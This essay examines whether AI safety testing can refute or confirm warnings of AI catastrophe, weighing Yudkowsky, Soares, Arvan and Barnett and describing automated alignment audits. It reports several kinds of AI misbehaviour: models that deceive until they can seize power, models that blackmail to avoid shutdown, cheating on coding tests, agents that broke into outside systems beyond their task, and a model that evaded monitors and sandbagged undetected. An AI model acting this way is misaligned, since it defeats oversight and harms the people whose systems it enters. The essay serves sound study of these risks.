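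Much of Soares's pessimism rests on his stated assumption that early AGIs will be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Many of his colleagues expect a slower transition in which no single AI has that opportunity. He says he has trouble picturing such a world and is not a good person to say what could justify trust in it. His three objections therefore matter much less to someone who expects AI to improve gradually.

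### Arvan's argument that testing can never work

The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further than Soares. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he claims to have proved that safety testing can at best give an illusion of success. He compares two rules an AI might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the AI gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. Both rules fit everything anyone could have observed before that date, so Arvan concludes that no research could have told them apart until it was too late.

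That date has passed, but anybody can write a new rule with a later date. There are infinitely many such rules, and Arvan argues that tests cover only a tiny part of the infinite range of situations an AI might face. No language model has really had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one behaves when it does.

The usual reply to Arvan's argument is that this is the problem of induction, which philosophers have discussed since David Hume in the eighteenth century. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented colour, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects the unexamined ones to be blue. If Arvan's argument showed that people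 can never know how an AI will behave, it would also show that they can never know whether bread will nourish them tomorrow.

Barnett and colleagues make a similar point against Yudkowsky and Soares. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, the motive may be generosity or a plot to poison everyone. Both explanations fit what the coworker did, but nobody should take the poisoning explanation seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

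Arvan's own solution faces the same problem. He thinks that people can get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI only in the way they get it from each other, through police, armies and social practices that deter misbehaviour. But an AI that has always responded to deterrence could later stop responding to it. His proposal can work only if past behaviour gives some reason to expect deterrence to keep working, and if it does, good behaviour in tests may also give some reason to expect good behaviour later.

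So the argument does not prove that testing is useless, but it points to a real difficulty. An AI with harmful goals has an obvious reason to behave well until it can succeed, which makes such behaviour much less far-fetched than emeralds changing colour on an arbitrary date. The history of military coups shows that people sometimes cooperate until they can rebel successfully. People can also draw on a lifetime of dealing with other human beings when they judge their colleagues, but they have only a few years' experience of language models.

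The important question is how likely training is to produce an AI that behaves well only until it has a chance to pursue a hidden goal. Optimists can say that such an AI is more complicated than an honest one, because it needs both the hidden goal and a way of recognising its opportunity. Pessimists can answer that it needs no special mechanism, because any AI with a strong long-term goal that people would oppose could work out for itself that it should wait. Arvan's infinitely many rules don't help settle this, since most of them are as contrived as grue.

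Arvan also generalises too quickly from behaviour to "research" as a whole. Two rules that produce the same behaviour today may differ internally. For example, a program that checks the date contains instructions for doing so. Arvan answers that researchers have not really mapped the minds of language models, and that models can always learn misaligned concepts later. The first may well be true of current methods. The second is a reason to inspect a model again whenever it learns something new, but it doesn't show that inspection is useless.

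His examples also count against the idea that a hostile AI would hide its hostility until it could win. Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot threatened a philosophy professor within months of large language models reaching the public, and Google's Gemini told a user to die. An AI following that strategy would have done neither. In later systems, training may remove such obvious misbehaviour and leave whatever is harder to detect.

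### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks people must align a dangerous AI on the first critical try, because they could not go back and try again if it destroyed the world. He still agrees that developers can learn all sorts of things from testing weaker systems. In *AGI Ruin*, he says that if people could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed the world, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

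He gives several reasons why lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. One is that developers have to train an AI in settings where it can't do serious harm. A more intelligent AI also has more options, both in the world and in its own thinking. Some problems may therefore appear only once the AI is dangerous, and others may come back after developers think they have fixed them.

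Yudkowsky's main example is deception. An AI has to be fairly capable before it can change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Lacking better information, he guesses that about half the problems of superintelligence appear before this one. If so, the rest would first appear in systems that might already be able to hide them.

Researchers can try to produce such problems early, in a laboratory, where mistakes are harmless. According to Yudkowsky, this helps to the extent that they foresee the problems that will matter, produce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work on stronger ones. He doubts that they can do this for all the really dangerous problems. Partial success would still reduce the risk, and by his own standard developers only need to get it below 50%.

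Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp line between "before" and "after" because there is a large range between an agent that can do nothing and one that can take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through this range too, resisting control in some circumstances and not in others, and they think developers will be able to observe and correct problems along the way. They make the same point about genetic engineering. If people made each generation a little more intelligent, a much later generation might be able to defeat everyone else, but there would have been many chances to notice something going wrong.

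Barnett and colleagues quote a reply from Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once mature they would "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow upbringing would make them safer.

However gradually AI improves, some system will be the first that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, unless people stop building more capable systems before then. If that system is only slightly more capable than one people have used safely for a year, the earlier system's record is good evidence about nearly everything the new one will do. But it may be poor evidence about whether the new system would try to take over, because the earlier one may never have had a realistic chance to.

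The comparison with Microsoft is also less reassuring than it seems because Microsoft consists of people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. Most of them would not want their employer to take over the world. A million copies of one AI model would not need salaries and might all have the same motives.

Older research on software gives some support to improvement by trial and error, but also suggests where it may slow down. Butler and Finelli describe a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. But the bugs that cause the most failures are the easiest to find. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend to the reliability that aircraft need, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years of testing. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)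 The gains in controllability that Barnett and colleagues cite may likewise have come from fixing the most obvious problems.

Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large programs reach a point where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They say that gradual improvement can earn a lot of trust in conventional engineering if each change is small, people use each version long enough to build up a convincing record, and engineers understand how the parts affect each other. AI development currently does badly on all three conditions. New models often arrive within months of the old ones, training can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended, and developers don't understand how the parts interact. These are reasons to develop AI more slowly and in smaller steps, rather than evidence that small steps would fail.

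### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two sides disagree about what will happen as AI systems become more capable. Both expect today's chatbots to be mostly helpful, so more examples of helpful chatbots will do little to settle their disagreement.

Developers could test this by taking the safety methods that worked on one generation of models and applying them, unchanged, to a much stronger generation in a secure setting. Each side would publish its predictions first. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the methods should keep working or get worse slowly enough for people to adjust them. If Yudkowsky is right, some should fail suddenly, and problems that developers thought they had solved should return. A series of these experiments covering several generations would show whether safety lessons generally carry over, though a single experiment would not be conclusive.

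Researchers could also write down the kinds of misbehaviour they expect before each new generation of models. If they foresee nearly every serious problem, producing problems early in the laboratory is a promising approach. If models keep misbehaving in ways nobody had thought of, more surprises are probably coming, and some may come too late to correct.

Researchers could also measure how differently a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and track that difference across generations of models. If the difference stayed small as models became better at recognising tests, that would suggest that their good behaviour is sincere, while a growing difference would suggest that clean test results are becoming less informative. Measuring it requires some tests that the model does not recognise, or a reliable way to read from its internal workings what it believes about its situation.

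Failed attempts to gain power would also be informative. If AI systems progress gradually from harmless to unstoppable, some misaligned ones should try to gain power before they are capable enough to succeed. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this pattern. People detected, investigated and survived it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But it came after years of patching, and at least one of the agents knew that it was going beyond its task. An absence of such incidents would be harder to interpret, because AI systems might have no motive to gain power or might have learned to wait.

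The pace of development matters even if Barnett and colleagues are right that capability grows smoothly. People need time to notice a problem, work out its cause, fix it and check the fix. Companies could publish how long this takes for serious problems and compare it with the time between model generations. If a problem usually takes a year to surface and a new generation arrives every six months, developers will be repairing old models while people already rely on newer ones with the same flaw.

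## Whether warnings of catastrophe can be refuted

Step 4 of the sceptical argument includes the accusation that nothing could count as evidence against warnings of AI catastrophe. If so, people could keep giving these warnings however well AI systems behaved. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Critics say the best-known warning, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rules out nothing that anyone could observe before superintelligence arrives.

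### The charge

The critics, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI models and wants AI to automate work, so they have a financial interest in the answer. They begin their essay by acknowledging that Mechanize's critics think its work will destroy the world. MIRI has interests too, since its donors tend to share its worries, but these interests don't make either side's arguments wrong.

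According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that present training methods give AI systems preferences very different from human ones, and that once such systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares support this by comparing training to evolution. They think predicting what a trained AI will want once it has more power is as hard as it would have been to predict that natural selection would produce a species that loves ice cream.

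Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between evolution and training. Evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree.

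They want predictions about superintelligence to follow from a theory that people can test on earlier systems, and they call a theory that cannot be tested this way "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one, which they say would be unreasonable.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's claim to be friendly is weak evidence, because developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". They add that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character, and that most of these would end badly if the AI pursued them hard enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would lead people to suspect a coworker of poisoning the homemade cookies they share.

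The example is less damaging than it looks, because nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies. If a company watched its staff constantly and dismissed everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would mainly show that people wanted to keep their jobs, but they still wouldn't be evidence of poison. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to discount an AI's friendly behaviour, but they need other evidence that the motives behind it are dangerous.

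Parts of the essay are hard to reconcile with the charge. Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this is what the theory "would most naturally predict". If the theory does predict plots that people would have caught by now, then it is falsifiable and has already done badly. (Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it predicts this, since an AI too weak to win has little reason to reveal a plot.)

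Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour in an online appendix as signs of "alien drives". These include a model that resorted to blackmail, models that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that became wildly antisemitic. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human and so supports a theory of "human drives" instead. But if evidence can favour human drives over alien ones, the theory of alien drives can be refuted.

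The list is more open to criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the view that "it's easy to make AIs nice", and almost any misbehaviour would count against that view. To support the claim that AIs have alien drives in particular, they need examples of behaviour that human drives would not produce. Their one candidate is the strange way models respond to inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues dismiss it because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs.

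The distinction may matter less than either side suggests. When a reader posted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because their aims would differ from everyone else's.

### Are the optimists' claims any more testable?

*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that an AI company make a bold public claim about its ability to control its AI, which events could then refute. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn commented that people worried about AI could already make surprising predictions themselves, about something other than human extinction. According to 1a3orn, MIRI put the chance of doom above 99% because of a deep insight into the nature of intelligence. An insight that good should also lead to confident predictions about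 the years before the disaster, just as an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where to look for it in the sky.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who shares many of MIRI's worries, replied that the pessimists had already made such predictions. About a decade earlier, when many people disagreed, they had said that AGI would probably arrive within their lifetimes. They had also said that it would be a single general system rather than a collection of narrow services, that it would act as an agent rather than a tool, and that companies and countries would sacrifice safety in a race to build it.

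Another commenter pointed out that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made the main forecasts in the 1990s, and Kokotajlo agreed that they deserved even more credit than Yudkowsky. These predictions have done well, but they are about how powerful AI will be and how people will build it. Someone could accept all of them and still expect AI to be friendly.

Kokotajlo's more general reply was that falsifiability is relative to the rival view. He used the well-known cartoon of a dog sitting calmly in a burning room. People who say the fire will kill the dog are making testable predictions against anyone who thinks it will soon go out. But if someone agrees that the room will get hotter and still thinks the dog will somehow survive, neither side is making testable predictions against the other. Similarly, if optimists and pessimists expect the same observations until superintelligence arrives, the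 optimists' prediction is as untested as the pessimists'.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the optimistic view as the one that has passed its tests. It is less convincing as an account of falsifiability. Karl Popper, who made the idea famous, thought that a scientific theory must rule something out, and a theory can fail to do this whatever rival theories predict. Suppose one geologist says a quiet volcano will erupt someday and another says it never will. Both may expect it to stay quiet tomorrow, but an eruption would refute the second geologist, while no number of quiet days would refute the first.

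A warning that AI will cause a catastrophe sooner or later can't be refuted, because it sets no deadline. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more specific claim, that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. A single superintelligence that was built this way and had the power to kill everyone, but left them alive, would refute it. That makes the claim bold by Popper's standard, but the decisive test can come only after someone has built such a superintelligence.

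When two theories fit everything observed so far, people have to choose between them on other grounds. 1a3orn would start from a strong presumption against prophecies of doom, since people who believed them in the past often ended up in cults or gave away their possessions for nothing. Kokotajlo would compare the theories' assumptions, their simplicity and the quality of the arguments for them. A reader of the Mechanize essay also appealed to logic, arguing that if a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, a more capable AI presumably could too, so people have reason to worry before any model has done it. But this reasoning shows only that an AI *could* deceive its trainers, which is not enough to support the claim in the book's title about what *will* happen.

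A confident warning also needs more support than a tentative one. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought people who put the chance of disaster at 90% have to justify that figure, whereas people who say "at least 5%" are mostly expressing uncertainty. MIRI has more to justify, because it said in its 2024 communications strategy that it believes nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

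Defenders of such confidence can argue that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than the middle. Nobody can predict the exact shape of an ice cube after two minutes in hot tea, but everyone knows it will melt. That is true, but people are confident about ice because they have often watched it melt and understand why, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. Even with ice, the theory that implies the cube will melt also implies that it will be smaller after one minute than at the start.

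### Untestable, untested and false

"Unfalsifiable" can mean that no possible observation would count against a claim. Suppose someone says that every AI has a hidden wish to harm people, which never affects its behaviour or leaves any trace in its weights. No experiment could refute this, and nobody would have a reason to care whether it was true.

Saying that a warning cannot be refuted can also mean that a test exists but nobody can carry it out in time. For example, an engineer may warn that a bridge will collapse if a 60-tonne lorry crosses it, when no lorry that heavy ever has. Sending one across would settle the question, but it would destroy the bridge if the engineer is right. Engineers can still measure the steel, calculate the stresses and load a model of the bridge until it breaks, so a claim that is dangerous to test directly may have parts that are safe to test.

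Neither of these makes a claim false. If nobody can test whether the bridge will collapse, nobody can test whether it will hold, so the lack of a test would be an odd reason to drive across. A claim is false only if it does not match the facts. People have good evidence that it is false when someone has tested it, directly or in parts, and it has failed.

The warning about superintelligence is a chain of claims that people can test at different times:

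| Claim in the warning | What would count against it | When anyone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives AI systems motives that developers did not intend | Reliable inspection of many models finds only the intended motives | Before superintelligence, if researchers learn to read motives |
| Better training does not fix this as AI becomes more capable | Unintended motives become rarer from one generation to the next | Before superintelligence, though the trend might not last |
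| An AI with such motives would seize power if it could | AI systems with unintended motives pass up real opportunities | Partly before, from small opportunities |
| A superintelligence that tried to seize power would succeed | It tries and people stop it | Only after it tries |

Barnett and colleagues' charge is strongest against the last claim in the table and weakest against the first two. Researchers could test those two without building a superintelligence, and refuting either would remove most of the support for the whole warning.

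### How far good behaviour should change anyone's mind

Even a theory that allows for good behaviour can lose support from it. Suppose that somebody gives even odds to a pessimistic and an optimistic view of the next model. On the pessimistic view, the model will behave well in a particular trial with probability 0.90, because it is either well behaved so far or hiding its motives. On the optimistic view the probability is 0.99. The model then behaves well. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the pessimistic view becomes

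(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.476,

or about 48%. Good behaviour counts against the pessimistic view, but only very slightly, because both views expected it.

Bad behaviour would have had a much larger effect. Its probability is 0.10 on the pessimistic view and 0.01 on the optimistic view, so a single failure would raise the probability of the pessimistic view from 50% to about 91%. It would then take about 24 good trials to bring that probability back to 50%.

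These effects must balance. Before the trial, there is a 94.5% chance that the probability will drop to 47.6% and a 5.5% chance that it will rise to 90.9%, which averages out at exactly 50%. So nobody can consistently treat misbehaviour as support for a warning and good behaviour as no evidence. If Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail and cheating in their favour, they must accept that models which never did either would have counted against them. They call the behaviour of language models a noisy source of evidence, and that noise must also weaken the six items on their own list.

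Small effects add up if the trials are independent. After 10 good trials, the probability of the pessimistic view would fall to about 28%, and after 50 to less than 1%. But a model that is friendly only because it has no chance of gaining power will be friendly in every conversation that gives it no such chance, just as some defects never show up in tests. The billions of harmless conversations that optimists could cite therefore don't settle the matter. A trial adds much evidence only if it differs from earlier ones in a way that might expose a bad motive.

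The figures 0.90 and 0.99 are made up, and someone who chose 0.99 for both views would learn nothing from either result. Real disputes are often about what these figures should be. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes today's friendly behaviour surprising, but Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. Both sides can judge this honestly after the fact and still be fooling themselves, so it helps to write the figures down beforehand.

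### Did the pessimists move the goalposts?

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting their theory whenever new evidence appears. Barnett had already made a more careful version of this complaint in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). GPT-4, released that year, usually followed people's intentions and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some people thought this refuted what MIRI had said for years. MIRI's defenders replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

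Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought an AI would fail to understand human values. He puts this at the top of his essay, as the one point he does not want readers to get wrong. But he distinguishes three tasks:

- getting an AI to understand what people value;
- getting a usable statement of those values, so that people can ask whether an outcome is good and get a reliable answer;
- getting an AI to pursue those values.

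An AI that understands human values, but hasn't been made to describe them accurately or care about them, may lie or stay silent when people ask about them. Barnett claims that MIRI used to think getting an AI to describe human values accurately would be hard, as well as getting it to care about them, and that GPT-4 showed accurate description to be much easier than MIRI expected.

Texts from before modern language models give him some support. In his essay on "the hidden complexity of wishes", Yudkowsky imagines asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building. The genie moves her away from the building without keeping her safe, because the wish left out most of what you wanted. Yudkowsky concludes that "We value many things, and no they are not reducible to valuing happiness". In 2016 Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."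 In a 2017 talk he discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

Other passages from the same period support MIRI's account. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI says that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals "must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". It compares such an AI to humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. But MIRI also says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible even for simple tasks, and proposes that AI systems learn them from data instead.

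Barnett reads the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care", the title of an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the same way. In his reading, the genie cares about the goal its programmers wrote down. It understands that they meant something else, but what they meant has no effect on it. The worry is that the programmers will write the goal down badly, and a reliable statement of human values would help with that.

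Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get superintelligences to model reality accurately. This answers a claim that Barnett had explicitly said he was not making. Soares remembered people arguing that an AI could obviously work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia, and that the hard part was making it care. He conceded that one supporting argument no longer applied. Some people might have expected humanity to be completely foreign to an AI developed with little exposure to people, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

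Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", before it could match humans in general science. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. The older expectation shows in a 2010 exchange, in which Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to a comment that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suspects that this expectation made specifying human values look harder than it was. If AI learned to understand language only just before it became extremely dangerous, people would have no time to use that understanding for alignment.

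The pessimists did hold views that later events could count against, and some of those views did badly. The record does not support the claim that they only ever worried about making AI care. But they had that worry before GPT-4, since the 2017 agenda states it plainly.

How much they should change their minds depends on how hard the remaining task is. Suppose that disaster follows if either task fails, and that they once gave each an independent 90% chance of failing, for a total risk of 99%. Learning that specifying values is easy would lower the risk only to 90%. But if they had given the task of making AI care a 50% chance of failing, the same news would cut the total risk from 95% to 50%. Someone who always thought making an AI care was nearly hopeless can therefore admit being wrong about specifying values and remain almost as worried, without changing their argument.

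People also disagree about how good the statement of values has to be. Barnett claims only that GPT-4 was approaching the moral judgement of an average human, and he thinks demanding more would be unreasonable. He points out that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes describes the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains.

This may be good enough for an assistant that asks before it acts. It is riskier for a powerful AI that searches billions of possible plans for the one a human-level judge scores highest. Such a search would tend to find the judge's mistakes, since a terrible plan that the judge overrates can outscore every good one. This also weakens one of Barnett and colleagues' later arguments. An AI that searches hard for high scores would be choosing inputs that trip up the judge, even if nobody is feeding a superintelligence inputs meant to trip it up.

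### What each side says would change its mind

Both sides have said something about the evidence that would move them, though rarely in the form of a number and a date:

- Barnett and colleagues want specific evidence that AI systems have malicious motives. They already accept risks that have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.
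- In his 2023 essay, Barnett offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. He also said that he did not expect near-future AI to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, or at any task like it.
- 1a3orn would take the pessimists' theory more seriously if it led to correct predictions that other people found surprising.
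- Bensinger and Soares have each given up an expectation or a supporting argument because of language models, though neither stopped expecting disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares discount most of what chatbots say about themselves, so further friendly conversations are unlikely to reassure them. Evidence from examining a model's internals could reassure them more, because Soares admits that his case against this approach is his weakest.

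People have also tried to settle the matter by betting. Bensinger quotes a critic who complained that an attempt to arrange a bet with Soares "went nowhere", and that Christiano's attempt with Yudkowsky had barely gone further. Bensinger objected to this account, and Christiano and Yudkowsky did bet on when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Yudkowsky put the chance of this by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano at 8%. Experimental models reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but it concerned how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which an AI can be good at whatever its motives.

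Bets on the catastrophe itself are awkward because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened. The optimist therefore usually pays now, and the pessimist pays back more later if everyone is still alive. Such a bet shows how sincerely people hold their views, but it produces no evidence about AI in the meantime.

The LessWrong post about OpenAI called for something better, a claim about controlling AI that anyone could test, that bore strongly on whether extreme measures were necessary, that politicians and the public would notice, and that a company would be willing to make. One possible claim would have been that none of a company's AI agents would break into anybody else's computers during the following year. If the company failed, people would have a clear warning, and if it succeeded, they would have real evidence that extreme measures weren't needed. The post left finding such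 a claim as an open problem and described the idea as extremely unrealistic, since a company has nothing to gain from making one.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems

Some leading companies would have lost that wager in 2026, when their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without permission. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the agents were taking tests of hacking ability at the time, so they were supposed to break into computers, but they chose the wrong targets.

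The attack bears on the goalpost dispute. Mickey's broom floods the room because nobody told it when to stop, but at least one of the agents knew that it was exceeding its task. This fits MIRI's claim that an AI can understand what people want without caring enough about it, rather than the old worry about badly specified goals. It also counts against Barnett's expectation that near-future AI would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, at least if such tasks include ones that an AI pursues far past the point where people would want it to stop.

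The incidents are much weaker evidence for the rest of the pessimists' theory. An agent that breaks rules to complete a task or raise a score is reward hacking on a larger scale. Barnett and colleagues had named this as one of the more plausible risks in November 2025. Human hackers break into computers for similar reasons, so the attack does not show that the agents' motives were alien. Nor does it show that any agent wanted power for its own sake or planned anything beyond the task.

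However, the incidents make it less reassuring that models have become more controllable since GPT-1, because an AI can become more obedient on average while its rare failures become far more harmful. The newer agents came out of the process of release and repair that Barnett and colleagues recommend. They are probably much better than GPT-1 at following instructions, but GPT-1 could not have broken into anything.

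One incident does not raise the probability of the pessimistic view to 91% here, because the earlier calculation was about a single trial and companies run agents on enormous numbers of tasks. Suppose an optimist expects one task in a million to end in unauthorised access, and a pessimist expects one in a thousand. Over ten million tasks, both should be almost certain of seeing at least one incident, so seeing one would barely help show who was right. The number of incidents would show this clearly, because the optimist expects about 10 and the pessimist about 10,000. Outsiders could make this comparison only if companies published how many tasks their agents attempted, as well as how many went wrong.

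Neither side can now say with much authority how likely it had considered such events, and it is easy to choose a convenient figure afterwards. If they had an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 under the pessimistic view and 60% under the optimistic view, someone who began at even odds between the two should move to about 57% confidence in the pessimistic view. If the chance under the optimistic view was only 20%, that person should move to 80%. Even if pessimists feel that they obviously expected this, they can claim full credit only if they would have become less worried had 2026 passed without any such incident.

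Later incidents could be more informative if people look for features that the two views predict differently. Barnett and colleagues' account would be more plausible if agents broke rules only to finish the task in front of them, and stopped once developers trained against this behavior. It would be less plausible if agents hid what they had done or kept access they no longer needed for the task.

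## How progress on alignment is measured

Before releasing a model, companies test how it behaves, and most of the results have been improving. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model of that name as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Nineteen days later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the new model had the best scores of any so far on Anthropic's own alignment audit. Each company used its own tests, so readers cannot tell from the announcements which model is better aligned. They would also need to know what the tests measure to judge how close either company is to a solution.

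### An audit step by step

Anthropic's main test is automated auditing, in which one AI probes another for misbehaviour and a third scores the result. It works roughly like this:

1. People write a short description of a scenario. In one of Leike's examples, the model will soon be shut down unless it harms humans.
2. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the target, which is the model that the developers want to assess. The auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the user, and makes up a result whenever the target uses a tool.
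3. If the target behaves well, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. It can even write the beginning of the target's reply and see how the target continues.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, reports that each model goes through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, and that a judge scores roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour.

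In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment that Anthropic has. He was worried in early 2025 because developers were making much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and one theory predicted that this would produce deceptive models with goals of their own. Several early models trained this way did behave badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued.

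Audit scores then improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 scored better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5. Leike acknowledges that the models' ability to recognise tests had some effect on the scores, but his best guess is that this effect was small compared with the improvement.

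Researchers call it "agentic misalignment" when a model with a task to do takes harmful action, such as blackmail, on its own initiative. Anthropic made some training data aimed at this problem, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate was "essentially 0". Leike concludes that simple interventions are very effective, but adds that it would be just as easy to train an evil version of Claude.

This is good evidence against the theory that more reinforcement learning inevitably makes models worse. But a rate near zero applies only to situations like those in the test. Even if a model behaved perfectly in all 2,300 sessions, developers could be 95% confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.13% of similar sessions. They would know much less about kinds of sessions that nobody had thought to write.

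The judge can also be wrong. It is a language model too, often from the same company as the target, so the two may share blind spots. If both classify a certain kind of half-truth as harmless, the audit will not count it as dishonest, no matter how many sessions the company runs.

### Misbehaviour that the audits missed

The 2026 break-ins by Claude models showed that Anthropic's audits could miss serious misalignment. In September, Anthropic wrote that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The models had been doing hacking exercises meant to be simulated, but a mistake left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic had never audited a model in an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the exercise was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

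The company then built such an exercise. Claude Mythos 5, the worst performer, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic had described Opus 5 at its release as its most aligned model to date on the behavioural audit. A model could therefore have the best score so far and still do something seriously harmful in nearly a third of attempts at a test that was missing from the audit. (The newer models acted only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which it was, so they might behave better in reality.)

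Anthropic says that building alignment tests representative of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem. Auditors choose scenarios that look likely to expose a fault, rather than ones that resemble ordinary use, so a score of 99% on an audit does not mean that the model is aligned 99% of the time in ordinary use.

A single score also obscures the choice of which behaviour to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 5.5, describes tests in which the model worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards. It refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison, despite having the best audit scores. Under Christiano's definition, this need not be a failure of alignment, because the model was doing what its user wanted. Someone who wants AI to be safe for everyone else would consider it a serious failure.

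Better behaviour also does not always mean less danger. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the model was its best aligned "by a significant margin" but also probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. More capable models can do more damage when they misbehave. Suppose an old model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and causes $100 of damage each time, while a new one misbehaves in one task in 100,000 and causes $10,000 of damage each time. The new model misbehaves a tenth as often, but the average damage per task rises from one cent to ten cents.

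Anthropic's audit scores improved, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents. The company does not rely on audits alone for such estimates. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. One is its alignment assessment, which by itself supports only "unlikely". The others are experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and an examination of how the company trained the models in question. These grounds are not fully independent, because a mistaken idea of what misalignment looks like could affect all four.

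OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from real work, so they are probably more representative than invented dilemmas.

But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

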